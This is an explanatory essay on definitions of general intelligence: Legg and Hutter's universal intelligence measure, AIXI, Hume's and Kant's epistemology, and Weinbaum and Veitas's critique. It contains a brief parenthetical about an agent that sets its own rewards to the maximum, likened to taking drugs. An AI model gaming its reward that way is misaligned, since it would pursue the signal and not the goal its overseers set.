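# Observer-independent environments and learning from experience as assumptions in definitions of general intelligence

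## The two assumptions and the terms they need

In artificial intelligence research, general intelligence is the capacity to do well at many different kinds of task, rather than only one, such as chess or speech recognition. Several researchers have tried to define it precisely enough to compare any two systems. Most of their definitions measure how well a system achieves given goals in a range of environments. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of universal intelligence is the best known.

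Definitions of this kind usually make two assumptions. The observer-independence assumption is that the environment and its laws do not depend on which system acts in it or who describes it. The experience assumption is that a system derives the knowledge it needs for intelligent behaviour from its own observations and interactions. *Open Ended Intelligence* (Weinbaum and Veitas, 2015) calls the first assumption realism and the second, after the philosopher David Hume, empiricism, and objects to both.

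A woman moves to a city she has never seen. On her first day she gets lost, rides a tram the wrong way and pays too much for coffee. After a month she crosses town without a map. The streets were the same before she came and would have been the same for any other newcomer, so she got lost only because she didn't know them. She learned them by walking, riding and asking. Her case illustrates both assumptions, that the environment is independent of the observer and that knowledge of it comes from experience, but it also shows that both are a little too simple. The price of the coffee may have depended on who was buying it. And she arrived already expecting tomorrow's tram to follow today's route, which nothing in this city had yet taught her.

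### Agent, environment, history, policy, reward, prior

The agent is the system whose intelligence is in question, and the environment is everything it interacts with. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The reward is a number, and the agent's task is to make the total as large as possible. For the newcomer, the reward might be minutes saved on the way to work. Weinbaum and Veitas point out that an environment does not literally give out rewards. Some of its states are better than others relative to the agent's goals, so somebody must have set those goals before a reward can be assigned.

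The history is the full sequence of actions, observations and rewards up to now. A policy is a rule that picks the next action based on the history. Formally, the agent is its policy, so two systems that would act alike after every possible history count as the same agent, whatever goes on inside them. The environment is also defined as a rule, which gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, given the history and the latest action.

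At the start, the agent does not know which environment it is in. Its prior is the set of weights it gives to the possible environments before it has observed anything. Someone who grew up in Manhattan may put most of her weight on cities laid out as a grid, and a morning in Venice will shift that weight quickly. "Prior" can also refer to the weights an evaluator gives to environments when scoring agents across many of them. The evaluator's prior affects the agent's score but not its actions, which depend partly on the agent's own prior.

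### Fixed law and fixed state

The observer-independence assumption fixes an environment's law but allows its state to change. In chess, the law is the rules and the state is the position of the pieces. Weinbaum and Veitas object that in this scheme the agent "cannot change the environment" and can only discover its behaviour and respond. Taken literally, this is wrong, because agents can change the state. A chess player changes the board with every move, and a newcomer who parks across a tram line changes the city for everyone waiting for a tram. Their more careful wording is that actions affect the environment only within constraints that its definition already contains.

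A fixed law can also depend on events long past. In chess, a king that has moved may not castle later, even if it has returned to its original square, so the position alone does not determine which moves are legal. An environment in the formal sense takes the whole history as input, so it can include this rule and much stranger ones. If the city council reroutes the trams once enough people complain, the city is still one fixed environment, because the rerouting is part of the rule. Almost any change that an agent's actions cause can be written into a longer rule in this way.

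That makes fixed law a weaker demand than it sounds, but it still excludes rules that depend on the agent's policy as well as on what the agent has done. Two newcomers who have behaved identically so far face the same odds at the next step, even if one of them is waiting for a chance to steal. Under this assumption, the city's police can follow people who have stolen, but they cannot read minds and follow someone who only plans to steal.

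### Two senses of observer-independence

"Observer" can mean the agent that acts inside the environment, or the person outside who describes the environment and scores the agent. Researchers tend to conflate the two meanings. For example, Weinbaum and Veitas define realism as the claim that all of existence has an observer-independent status, but then explain it as the claim that the environment exists independently of the agent interacting with it. Either claim can be true without the other.

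In the city with mind-reading police, the environment's law depends on which agent is there, yet any two people who studied the city would describe it the same way. In an ordinary city, the law does not depend on the agent, but the score depends on the scorer. Two assessors who agree about every street and tram may disagree about which of two newcomers is more intelligent, because one gives most weight to modern grids and the other to old towns with winding lanes. They may also disagree about whether the map on a newcomer's phone is part of her or part of the city. An argument that scores are relative to whoever assigns them therefore does not show that the environment is, and an argument that some environments respond to the agent's policy does not show that scoring is subjective. Critics of the first assumption usually address only one of these two kinds of dependence but write as if they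 had addressed both.

### Hume on ideas, induction and custom

Hume set out his position in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and again, more briefly, in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He begins by dividing the contents of the mind into impressions, which are sensations, passions and emotions as we have them, and ideas, which are the fainter images of these in thought. *Of the Origin of our Ideas*, the first section of the *Treatise*, claims that every simple idea, on its first appearance, derives from a simple impression that it resembles. Complex ideas need not match any impression, since the mind can build them from parts. Hume can imagine a New Jerusalem paved with gold, which he never saw, and he has seen Paris but cannot picture all its streets in their true proportions.

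Hume supports his maxim with everyday examples. We give a child the idea of scarlet by showing it something scarlet, a person born blind has no idea of colour, and nobody has an accurate idea of the taste of a pineapple without having eaten one. He admits one exception, that somebody who had seen every shade of blue except one could probably imagine the missing shade, but he thinks the case is too unusual to justify changing the general maxim. He also argues that impressions cause ideas because they have always come before the ideas that resemble them, so his claim about where ideas come from is itself a generalisation from past cases.

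In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, the fourth section of the *Enquiry*, Hume divides what we can reason about into relations of ideas and matters of fact. Thought alone can establish a relation of ideas, such as that three times five is half of thirty. A matter of fact could always have been otherwise without contradiction, so we need experience to establish it. Adam, even with perfect powers of reason, could not have told from water's transparency that it would suffocate him. But experience, strictly, covers only the cases we have met. Bread nourished me yesterday, and I expect the next loaf to do the same, but Hume finds no argument for this step from past cases to new ones.

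Henderson's *The Problem of Induction*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reconstructs the answer as a dilemma. The step from loaf to loaf assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which Henderson calls the uniformity principle. Hume recognises only two kinds of argument, and neither can establish this principle. A demonstrative argument can prove only what cannot be denied without contradiction, and nature could change its course without contradiction (Hume's example is trees that flourish in December and decay in May). An argument from experience would be circular, because every such argument already assumes that the future will resemble the past.

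Claiming only that the next loaf will probably nourish us does not help with Hume's problem, according to an essay on the problem and artificial general intelligence in the journal Glass Bead. If "probable" means what has happened most often, we need a reason to think that past frequencies will continue. If it means something else, we need a reason to expect the probable thing to happen instead of the improbable one. Henderson is more open to the probabilistic claim. Pure reason cannot show that the next loaf is certain to nourish us, but Hume's first horn does not rule out an argument from pure reason that it is likely to, and several philosophers have tried to construct one.

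People still expect bread to nourish them. In *Sceptical Solution of these Doubts*, the next section of the *Enquiry*, Hume imagines a person with the strongest powers of reason who is suddenly brought into the world. At first he sees only that one event follows another. Once he has repeatedly found heat joined with flame, he expects heat when he sees a flame, though he has discovered no argument for expecting it. Hume thinks reason would have drawn this conclusion from a single case, since the later cases are no different from the first. He attributes the expectation instead to custom or habit, "a principle of human nature" for which he offers no deeper cause. He adds that such a necessary operation is unlikely to have been left to reasoning, which is slow, absent in the first years of infancy and liable to error, and that nature implanted an instinct for it instead.

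Hume's account therefore gives the mind a disposition to expect repetition and three principles that connect ideas: resemblance, contiguity in time or place, and cause or effect. In a note to the *Enquiry*, he allows that if "innate" means original, copied from no earlier perception, then all our impressions are innate and our ideas are not. Weinbaum and Veitas credit him with the view that all sense-making, and with it all knowledge and intelligent behaviour, must derive from sense experience. This is about right for the materials of thought but too strong for the mechanisms that work on them, because custom makes experience useful and does not itself come from experience.

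Custom plays part of the role that a prior plays for an agent. Suppose an agent must predict each morning whether the tram will run, and starts by giving equal weight to every possible sequence of running and not running. The tram then runs on a hundred mornings in a row. Half of the sequences that fit this record have the tram running tomorrow and half do not, just as on the first day, so the agent has learned nothing about tomorrow. To learn, it has to start with weights that favour some patterns over others.

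### Kant's reply

Immanuel Kant credited Hume with interrupting his "dogmatic slumber", but thought that the mind contributes more than habit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant and Hume on Causality* (2008), he replied that concepts such as cause do not come from experience, but that "experience is derived from them". Suppose a man notices that whenever the sun has shone on a body for long enough, the body is warm. He is reporting the order of his own perceptions, and the report is valid only for him. If he judges that the sun warms the body, he claims something that holds for everyone and at all times. That claim needs the concept of cause, which he could not have drawn from his perceptions because they show only that one thing usually follows another, not that it must. For Kant, space and time are also forms that the mind supplies. Experience, by which he means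 knowledge of objects that others can know too, cannot be the source of these forms because it requires them. This bears on the second sense of observer-independence, since the judgement about the sun is valid for every human judge but still depends on judging, because on Kant's account the general laws of nature are laws of the understanding. Whether any of this answers Hume is still disputed, and the entry reports no consensus even on what Kant's answer is supposed to be.

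### Where knowledge comes from and what justifies prediction

"Empiricism" covers a claim about origin, that knowledge comes from experience. It is easy to slide from this to a claim about justification, that experience entitles us to our predictions. The old legal terms for the two issues are *quid facti* (the question of fact) and *quid juris* (the question of right). The Glass Bead essay rejects the Kantian charge that Hume confused them. It treats his problem as a question of right, namely what makes our beliefs about the unobserved count as knowledge, however we came by them.

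Henderson also distinguishes two conclusions within the argument. The first is that no chain of reasoning leads from the fact that past loaves nourished us to the claim that the next one will. The second is that the inference is unjustified, which follows only if we add the premise that an inference without such a chain lacks justification. Some recent commentators think Hume drew only the first conclusion, and his remark that only a fool or a madman would dispute the authority of experience gives them some support. Custom explains why we expect the next loaf to nourish us, but doesn't settle whether we are right to expect it.

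The experience assumption is about where an agent's knowledge comes from, so it can fail even when the agent predicts well. A newcomer with a good map drawn by her cousin can find her way through streets she has never walked as well as if she had explored them herself. The assumption can also hold when the agent can't justify its predictions. A woman who learned a tram route by riding it every day has no non-circular argument that the tram will go the same way tomorrow.

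A score made up of rewards does not require such an argument. An agent scores well if its predictions come true, whether it learned to make them or had them built in. Learning matters to the score because the range of environments is wide, and an agent built for one city does badly in the next. But this range means the evaluator faces Hume's difficulty again, because they have to decide how much weight to give to cities where the trams abandon their routes overnight. If the evaluator weights every sequence of tram mornings equally, every predictor is right half the time on average, so the score can't distinguish between agents.

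## Legg and Hutter's definition of universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, avoid this difficulty by giving simple environments more weight than complicated ones. They wanted a measure that would work for humans, dogs, flies, robots and chat programs. They began with what psychologists already meant by intelligence, so that the final equation would describe intelligence and not a related quantity, and introduced the weighting late in the construction.

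### From ten definitions to one sentence

Legg and Hutter start from ten definitions of intelligence by psychologists. W. F. Dearborn called it "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience", R. Pinter called it the ability to adapt to relatively new situations, and Robert Sternberg calls it skill in achieving whatever you want in life. Legg and Hutter see three features in common. Intelligence belongs to an individual who is dealing with something outside them. It involves success, which requires a goal, though different people may have different goals. The emphasis on learning and adapting implies that the individual doesn't fully know the environment in advance. From these features they arrive at the definition "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

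A year earlier, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) had described success through learning from experience as perhaps the most common expert view of intelligence. The evidence for that is mixed. Three of the ten definitions mention learning and three others mention adapting instead, and Legg and Hutter chose these ten because they thought the definitions expressed a similar view. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers about seventy. The words "learn" or "learning" occur in twelve of the eighteen from reference works and groups of experts, but in only five of the thirty-five by individual psychologists and two of the eighteen by AI researchers. The psychologists write more often of adapting, or of dealing with something new. They agree fairly well that intelligence shows itself in unfamiliar situations, but agree less that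 people handle those situations by learning.

Learning doesn't appear in Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition. They consider it implicit, because learning helps an agent succeed in many environments. Dearborn made learning part of what intelligence is, whereas Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of whatever capacities an agent has. By their definition, an agent that did well in every environment without learning would count as intelligent.

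Legg and Hutter discuss H. Woodrow's definition of intelligence, "the capacity to acquire capacity", and ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. They think that solving a hard problem at once shows experience more than intelligence, and that solving it eventually may take no more than trying every option. They settle on the ability to learn as quickly as the problem allows. They also prefer tests in which the subject gets feedback and can improve, because an ordinary IQ test may penalise someone who learns fast but had little schooling.

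### Two rules that take turns

In the formal version, the agent and the environment take turns, and the environment goes first. It sends a percept, which consists of an observation o and a reward r, and the agent answers with an action a. The history then grows like this:

o₁ r₁ a₁ o₂ r₂ a₂ o₃ r₃ …

The agent is a rule called π (pi), and π(a₂ | o₁ r₁ a₁ o₂ r₂) is the probability that its second action is a₂, given everything that came before. The environment is a rule of the same kind, called μ (mu), and μ(o₃ r₃ | o₁ r₁ a₁ o₂ r₂ a₂) is the probability of the third percept, given the history and the latest action. Each reward is a number from 0 to 1. Legg and Hutter use rewards to convey the goal because they can't assume that every agent understands language. They put no limits on π, which may be a computer program, a function that no computer could calculate, or a human pressing buttons.

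Their example is the Two Coins Game. In each round somebody tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins, and a wrong one wins nothing. With fair coins, the chances are one quarter for no heads, one half for one head and one quarter for two. If the player guesses one, the environment's rule is therefore:

- μ(one head, $1 | guess one) = 1/2
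- μ(no heads, $0 | guess one) = 1/4
- μ(two heads, $0 | guess one) = 1/4

These lines omit the earlier history because it doesn't affect the coins. Legg and Hutter's printed rule assigns the full probability of losing to each losing outcome, so its probabilities add up to more than one, but the game they intend is clear. The best policy is to guess one every time, which wins half of the rounds.

Now suppose that each coin lands heads with probability 0.8. Guessing two heads wins with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, guessing exactly one wins with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, and guessing none wins with probability 0.04. This is a different environment, with a different μ, and the player can tell the two environments apart only by watching how the coins land.

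### The value of an agent in one environment

Legg and Hutter next need a single number for how well an agent does in one environment. Adding up its rewards is not enough, because agents may earn them at different times. In their example, one agent quickly finds a way to get a reward of 0.9 in every round. Another explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then gets 1.0 every time. After 100 rounds the first has about 90 and the second has 36. The second agent catches up around round 640 and leads from then on, so which agent is better depends on how much we care about later rewards.

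The usual remedy in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from rewards, is to shrink a reward by a constant factor for every round of waiting. With a factor of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 that is 100 rounds away is worth only about 0.004, and the agent plans roughly 20 rounds ahead. Legg and Hutter reject this because any fixed factor sets a horizon, and some task will always need a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. They therefore admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1, and define the value of agent π in environment μ as the expected total:

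V(π, μ) = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1

E means the average over all the histories that π and μ could produce together, each weighted by its probability. The relative weight of early and late rewards now depends on each environment's own reward schedule. The Two Coins Game currently breaks the limit on total reward, since a player could keep winning dollars forever. We can fix this by stopping after 1,000 rounds and giving a reward of 1/1000 for each correct guess. V is then the expected share of rounds that the player wins.

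A cap on rewards is natural in a game but seems odd if the environment is the universe. Legg and Hutter reply, as Weinbaum and Veitas would later, that no universe literally gives out rewards. Strictly, they say, a third component, a goal system, should interpret the environment and issue the rewards, and the cap would restrict that system. They include the goal system in μ for convenience. (If it were part of the agent, the agent could simply award itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs.) The reply works as a defence of the cap, but it means that μ combines facts that don't depend on anyone's interests, such as how the coins fall, with somebody's decisions, such as making a correct guess worth a dollar.

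### Computable environments

Legg and Hutter also require μ to be computable, which means that a program could calculate the probabilities it gives. Outcomes can still be random. A fair coin qualifies because a very short program can state that heads has probability one half, even though no program can predict the tosses. Legg and Hutter would have liked to include every possible probability rule, but there are uncountably many, and some have no finite description, so nobody could use them to test an agent on a computer. Most would also have little structure for an agent to learn from. This second reason is relevant to the assumption about learning from experience, because it favours environments where such learning is possible.

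Some critics find the restriction to computable environments too strong, since the physical universe might not be computable. Legg and Hutter answer that standard physics contains no law known to be uncomputable. Quantum theory and chaotic systems can be extremely hard to compute, but not impossible. If physicists discovered an uncomputable process, a new model of computation would probably follow, and a new version of the definition could use it. Even without a new version, they argue, computable laws would still describe our universe very accurately in a huge range of situations, so an agent that copes with many computable environments would probably cope here too. This last argument is the strongest, because it doesn't depend on the universe being computable. However, it only concerns our universe, and the definition averages over a vast number of environments that are nothing like it.

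### Simplicity and the final score

Equal weights are impossible with infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter weight each environment by its Kolmogorov complexity, K. The K of a string of symbols is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop prints it, while a long irregular string usually has no program much shorter than itself. Legg and Hutter number all the computable environments and define each environment's K as the K of its number. An environment μ has weight 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit of K halves its weight.

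A complex environment need not be difficult. Legg and Hutter imagine one with a rich and intricate structure that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Few agents could predict this environment, but every agent would perform perfectly in it. Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty because they want to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

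Universal intelligence, written Υ (upsilon), puts the pieces together:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The Σ adds up the agent's values in all computable environments with bounded total reward, with each value multiplied by that environment's weight.

The two versions of the coin game show how this works. Suppose there are only these two environments instead of infinitely many, and give them invented complexities of 5 bits for the fair game and 8 bits for the biased one. Their weights are then 1/32 and 1/256. One agent always guesses one, and another always guesses two. A third counts the heads and changes its guess if the coins seem biased. For simplicity, we use each agent's long-run average reward per round, ignoring the few rounds the third agent loses while learning.

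| Agent | Fair coins (weight 1/32) | Biased coins (weight 1/256) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses one | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.0169 |
| Always guesses two | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.0103 |
| Learns the bias | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.0181 |

The learner scores highest, but only about 7% above the agent that always guesses one, because the biased game has so little weight. If both games had the same weight, the learner would be 39% ahead. The two agents that never learn would also change places, with always guessing two scoring slightly more than always guessing one. The evaluator's choice of weights therefore determines which of these two agents ranks as more intelligent. No choice of weights puts either of them above the learner, because it does at least as well as they do in both games.

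### How the sample agents rank

No program can compute K in general, so nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Legg and Hutter rank some sample agents by argument, without calculating their scores. An agent that acts at random comes near the bottom because it misses even simple regularities. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low, because it plays superbly in one fairly complex environment and fails almost everywhere else.

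A simple learning agent ranks higher than both. It keeps a table of how much reward each action has brought after each observation, and takes the action with the best record 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. Legg and Hutter argue that nearly every environment has some regularity that such an agent can use. But it would miss the pattern in an environment that gives reward only when an action differs from the one before, since its table doesn't record its own previous action. An agent whose table goes back two rounds would find the pattern, so it ranks higher still.

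They rank this agent below one that also plans two steps ahead. Their example is a playground slide, where the agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then get a larger one for sliding down. Over two rounds, climbing and sliding yields more than five times as much reward as resting, but an agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, except when it occasionally climbs at random.

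Legg and Hutter do not say where humans fall on their scale of universal intelligence. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, and it is hard to know how it would cope with other kinds of complex environment. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) placed humans more confidently, ranking them above every AI system of its day because each system could achieve goals only in a narrow domain.

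AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter (2003) had already described in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, starts with a prior that gives more weight to simpler environments. At each step it discards or downgrades the environments that fit the history badly, considers every possible future, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No agent has a higher Υ than AIXI if AIXI and the evaluator use the same reference machine. With a badly chosen machine for its prior, though, AIXI can score close to the minimum, as *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) points out.

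A miniature AIXI could play the coin game by considering only the fair and biased versions, with the weights above. It starts with odds of 8 to 1 on fair coins and guesses one head. Two heads are 2.56 times as likely with the biased coins, so if the first two rounds both bring two heads, the odds on fair coins fall to about 1.2 to 1. The agent now guesses two heads, even though the coins are still probably fair by its own odds. Compared with guessing one, this gains 0.32 per round on average if the coins are biased and loses only 0.25 if they are fair.

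The real AIXI does this with all computable environments at once, which no computer could do. Hutter reports a proof that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. This is weaker than being the best agent in each environment, because an agent built for one environment can beat AIXI there and do worse in others.

### Where the assumptions enter the equations

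The notation V(π, μ) expresses the observer-independence assumption by treating the agent π and the environment μ as separate inputs, so either can be replaced without changing the other. The law μ is fixed before the first step, and its outputs depend on the history but never on π itself. This is independence from the agent only, since the score still depends on whoever chooses the reference machine and the rewards.

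The definition assumes that an agent learns from experience, since π takes only the history as input and the agent has no direct access to μ. If the fair game and the biased game have produced the same tosses so far, the agent has to treat them alike, and only further percepts can distinguish them.

Hutter's picture of this arrangement contains both assumptions. The agent and the environment are two Turing machines, simple abstract computers that read and write symbols on tapes. They share one tape for actions and one for percepts, and each has a private work tape that the other can't access. The environment can therefore react only to the agent's actions, and the agent has to infer the laws of its world from its percepts.

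The formalism allows an agent to start out with knowledge. The player who always guesses two has a fact about biased coins built in, and AIXI has a prior over environments. The formalism only rules out a private source of information about which environment the agent is in.

For an agent to learn in Legg and Hutter's sense, its actions only have to depend on its history in the right way. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table, and he denied that it was intelligent. Legg and Hutter answer that they "simply do not care" how an agent produces its actions, as long as it does well in a wide range of environments. They define an agent only by its policy, so such a table can score as well as a system that works out each action afresh.

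### Actions that change the world for good

In the coin game, guesses have no effect on the coins, but in most environments in the definition, the agent's actions affect what happens later. μ can depend on the distant past, so an action at the first step can still matter at the millionth. In chess, for example, a player who has moved their king can't castle later in the game.

In one of Hutter's examples, an agent earns holidays by working. Working n days in a row entitles it to n² days off, and only days off bring a reward. An agent with 110 days to live does best to work for the first ten and rest for the other hundred. If it repeatedly works two days and takes four off, it gets only about 73 days off.

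His starkest example, HeavenHell, has two actions and two possible environments. In the first environment, action 0 at the first step leads to heaven, where every reward is 1, and action 1 leads to hell, where every reward is 0. In the second environment, the outcomes are swapped. Both environments follow fixed, very simple laws that the agent cannot change, yet its first action alone determines all its later rewards.

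HeavenHell is also a hard case for the experience assumption. The agent can find out which environment it is in only by acting, and by then the knowledge is useless. No policy can do well in both environments, and choosing by coin toss earns half the maximum reward in each on average. Hutter suggests that it would be fairer to count the wrong choice as a single mistake than as the loss of every later reward, because the agent had too little information to choose correctly. Υ adds up rewards, so it counts the whole loss. An agent with the right first move built in would beat the best learner in that environment, and Υ offsets this advantage only because it also includes the other environment, where the same move is wrong.

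### The definition in 2026

Researchers still use the definition, mostly to think about very capable systems. For example, *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) quotes the informal version, connects its emphasis on many tasks and environments with AIXI, and compares it with a later definition that prioritizes adaptation.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, make the most prominent recent use of the score in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond the human level. They use "AGI" for a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI" for one that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Universal AI, which they identify with AIXI, is the upper limit. They take from the score the idea that all three lie on one continuous scale, but give no values of Υ for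 AGI or ASI. They call their use of the score "not literal" and say the tasks could be restricted to those of current and future human interest, though a strict restriction would lose many of AIXI's guarantees.

Safety researchers have had a more practical reason to adopt the definition. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* argues that if two agents with very different scores have conflicting goals in a shared environment, the one with the higher score will typically win. Because Υ is an average, a higher score doesn't guarantee a win in every environment. For example, the table-keeping agent scores higher than Deep Blue but would lose to it at chess.

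Language models also raise the question of when an agent's experience begins. A trained model has learned from an enormous amount of text before it is tested, while AIXI starts with only its prior. Genewein and colleagues therefore think researchers should either compare AIXI with a model's architecture and training algorithm or first give AIXI the same training data. The equation for Υ, however, evaluates each policy as it is at the first step, whether its knowledge came from a designer or from earlier training.

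## Weinbaum and Veitas's objection to both assumptions

Weinbaum and Veitas argue that a definition which scores a policy only from its first step leaves out the earlier process that separates the agent from its surroundings, gives it abilities and settles what counts as success. They regard this process as the more general kind of intelligence. They list the definition's assumptions, trace them to Hume and Kant, and propose a concept of intelligence that makes fewer assumptions.

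### Four presumptions

The definition assumes a distinct agent, with a boundary that separates it from the environment and fixes how the two can interact. It leaves out how that boundary forms. An animal begins as a single cell, becomes a lump of identical cells, and only later develops a skin that separates it from its surroundings. Weinbaum and Veitas hold that such self-organisation can be gradual and can show a kind of intelligence that the definition doesn't consider.

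Such definitions also assume that the environment is fully specified before the agent arrives and is the same for every observer. When AIXI updates its prior, it only reduces its ignorance of that environment. Weinbaum and Veitas object that this leaves out cases in which agent and environment shape each other, such as two agents whose goals form only as they interact.

In Weinbaum and Veitas's view, general intelligence begins before there is a goal to turn a situation into a problem. It begins "in the formation or identification of the problems to be solved". For example, once a newcomer to a city has a job there, she can try to shorten her trip to work, and the minutes she saves measure how well she does. Before that, she has to find out what she wants from the city, and minutes saved can't measure how well she does that.

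Finally, the definition assumes an agent that already has a memory for past interactions and enough computing power to match actions to observations. Agents don't appear ready-made, so some evolutionary process must have produced these capacities, and the definition leaves that process out.

Legg and Hutter's equation makes the first two presumptions. It makes the third in a different form, because the goal is part of μ and the agent doesn't have to possess it. It doesn't make the fourth, because π can be any rule and even an agent acting at random gets a score, so no ability is presupposed. The equation does, however, fix the list of possible actions and percepts in advance.

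A measure can also ignore the origin of what it measures without being wrong. Kitchen scales weigh a loaf correctly however it was baked. Weinbaum and Veitas answer that the process of production is itself intelligent and deserves a score. Their main example is natural evolution, which they say deserves the name of general intelligence "more than anything else". To score evolution with Υ, someone would have to decide what its actions, percepts and rewards are, because nothing in nature determines them. The definition therefore leaves something out, but whether that thing is intelligence depends partly on what the word means.

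### What can change and what can't

Weinbaum and Veitas are right that the agent cannot change the environment's laws, but it can change the environment's state. They also object that the definition treats the agent and the environment unequally, because experience changes the agent profoundly while the environment changes only within limits set in advance. This misreads the formalism, in which π, like μ, is the same rule from the first step to the last. The newcomer who learns the tram routes follows one policy throughout, which covers both how she acts on her first day and how she acts after a month of riding. As she learns, her state changes under a fixed rule, just as the city's does. The treatment seems unequal only if we compare the agent's state with the environment's law.

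A narrower version of the objection still holds, because no history, however long, can add a new kind of action or make part of the environment μ into part of the agent π. The formalism therefore excludes agents that grow, merge or split, unless they are modelled from the start as one agent with a changing state.

### The argument against a universal goal

Legg and Hutter average over environments to avoid favouring any one of them. Weinbaum and Veitas call it absurd to average over all goals to avoid tying the agent to a particular one, because whatever an agent does to achieve some goals will be detrimental to the opposite ones.

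We can test this with a robot that makes 100 turns and receives its score only at the end. Under goal A the score is the share of left turns, and under goal B it is the share of right turns. A robot that turns left with a share x scores x under A and 1 − x under B. If both goals have equal weight, its average is

½x + ½(1 − x) = ½

This is the same for every x. The robot that always turns left, the one that always turns right and the one that spins at random all score 0.5, so the measure doesn't distinguish them. The argument therefore works.

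Now give goal A a weight of 3/4 and goal B a weight of 1/4. The average becomes

¾x + ¼(1 − x) = ¼ + ½x

Scores now run from 0.25 for a robot that always turns right to 0.75 for one that always turns left. Every left turn still harms goal B, but the harm no longer cancels the gain. Υ already works this way. It sums over opposite goals, because its environments contain the reward rules, and it gives more weight to environments with shorter descriptions.

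Equal weights also don't produce a tie if the robot sees a reward after each turn. It can turn left once and switch to right if the reward is zero, which earns 1 under goal A and 0.99 under goal B. The argument therefore works only if the robot gets no useful feedback, or if the set of goals is so large and so evenly weighted that past rewards don't help predict future ones.

Weinbaum and Veitas could reply that a weighting of 3/4 to 1/4 favours one goal and so isn't universal. They describe setting a goal as an event that breaks a symmetry, and unequal weights break it too. They would be correct, but they would have to drop the charge of absurdity. The question of who chose the weights would remain, and evaluators face the same question when they choose a reference machine.

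### Humean and Kantian at once

According to Weinbaum and Veitas, the definition assumes realism about the environment and Humean empiricism about experience. They then raise a chicken-and-egg problem, which they take from the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze. If all sense-making comes from experience, a subject must already exist to have the experience. But a subject who can have experiences has already made some sense of things, so the subject's origin is left unexplained.

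Kant answered that the subject supplies the forms and concepts that experience requires. Weinbaum and Veitas object that this places a primal intelligence before all experience without explaining where that intelligence comes from. They add that the definition of general intelligence follows Kant after all, since its agent must have capacities and goals before it observes or acts.

The charges that the definition follows both Hume and Kant are consistent because they concern different things. AIXI is empiricist in that it learns which environment it is in only from its percepts. The part Weinbaum and Veitas call Kantian is its prior and its rule for choosing actions, which are in place before the first percept. In Hume's own account, custom is also in place before experience. The comparison with Kant is loose too, because Kant thought that every human mind must have the same categories, whereas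 a programmer can give AIXI a different prior by picking another reference machine. The Kantian charge also fits AIXI better than it fits the definition, which will score even an agent with no built-in equipment.

Weinbaum and Veitas also worry that prior categories and goals limit how general an agent's intelligence can be. Prior categories and goals do limit it, but an agent with no initial leanings would not be more general, because it could not learn. Animals got their initial leanings from natural selection. Weinbaum and Veitas would agree and say that this supports their objection, because the definition ignores the process that produced those leanings.

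### Individuation

Hume explains how objects of experience produce a subject, and Kant explains how a subject produces its objects. Deleuze's transcendental empiricism tries to avoid both starting points by asking how subject and objects could arise from a field that contains neither. Weinbaum and Veitas therefore ask what it means to become intelligent rather than what it means to be intelligent.

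Weinbaum and Veitas take their account of becoming from another French philosopher, Gilbert Simondon. He treats individuation, the process that forms individuals such as a tree or a person, as basic, whereas we usually treat the individuals as basic and think of their origin as a change from one individual into another. For Simondon, an individual is a relatively stable phase in this process, and it takes shape together with its surroundings, each determining the other.

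Weinbaum and Veitas give the example of two people arguing. They need to act together but see the situation differently, which is what Simondon calls incompatibility. Each wants to keep their own convictions and change the other's, and these desires are the intensities, or differences that drive change. While they keep talking without agreeing, the situation is metastable. One of them may suddenly see the other's point, or they may find that they disagree more deeply than they thought. If they settle something, the tension drops and they gain a shared position that both will rely on later. If the tension grows too strong, the argument may turn into a physical fight. In a more extreme case, the two don't share a language, and one of them has to work out whether a strong hug is friendly or threatening.

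Over time the pair develops its own identity, made up of what the two have settled, though whatever remains unsettled can still transform the pair or break it up. Weinbaum and Veitas call such a construction an assemblage, a term from Deleuze and Félix Guattari. Its parts keep their own identities and can leave. For example, a football club may replace every player over twenty years and remain the same club, though its style gradually changes. Weinbaum and Veitas think most things we call individuals have a fluid identity of this kind.

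Weinbaum and Veitas distinguish individuation from ordinary self-organisation, in which a system settles into one of several states that were possible from the beginning. In individuation, the set of possible states also changes. Structures permit certain operations, which produce new structures, which permit further operations. They compare this to a program that can rewrite its own code because the data it changes includes that code.

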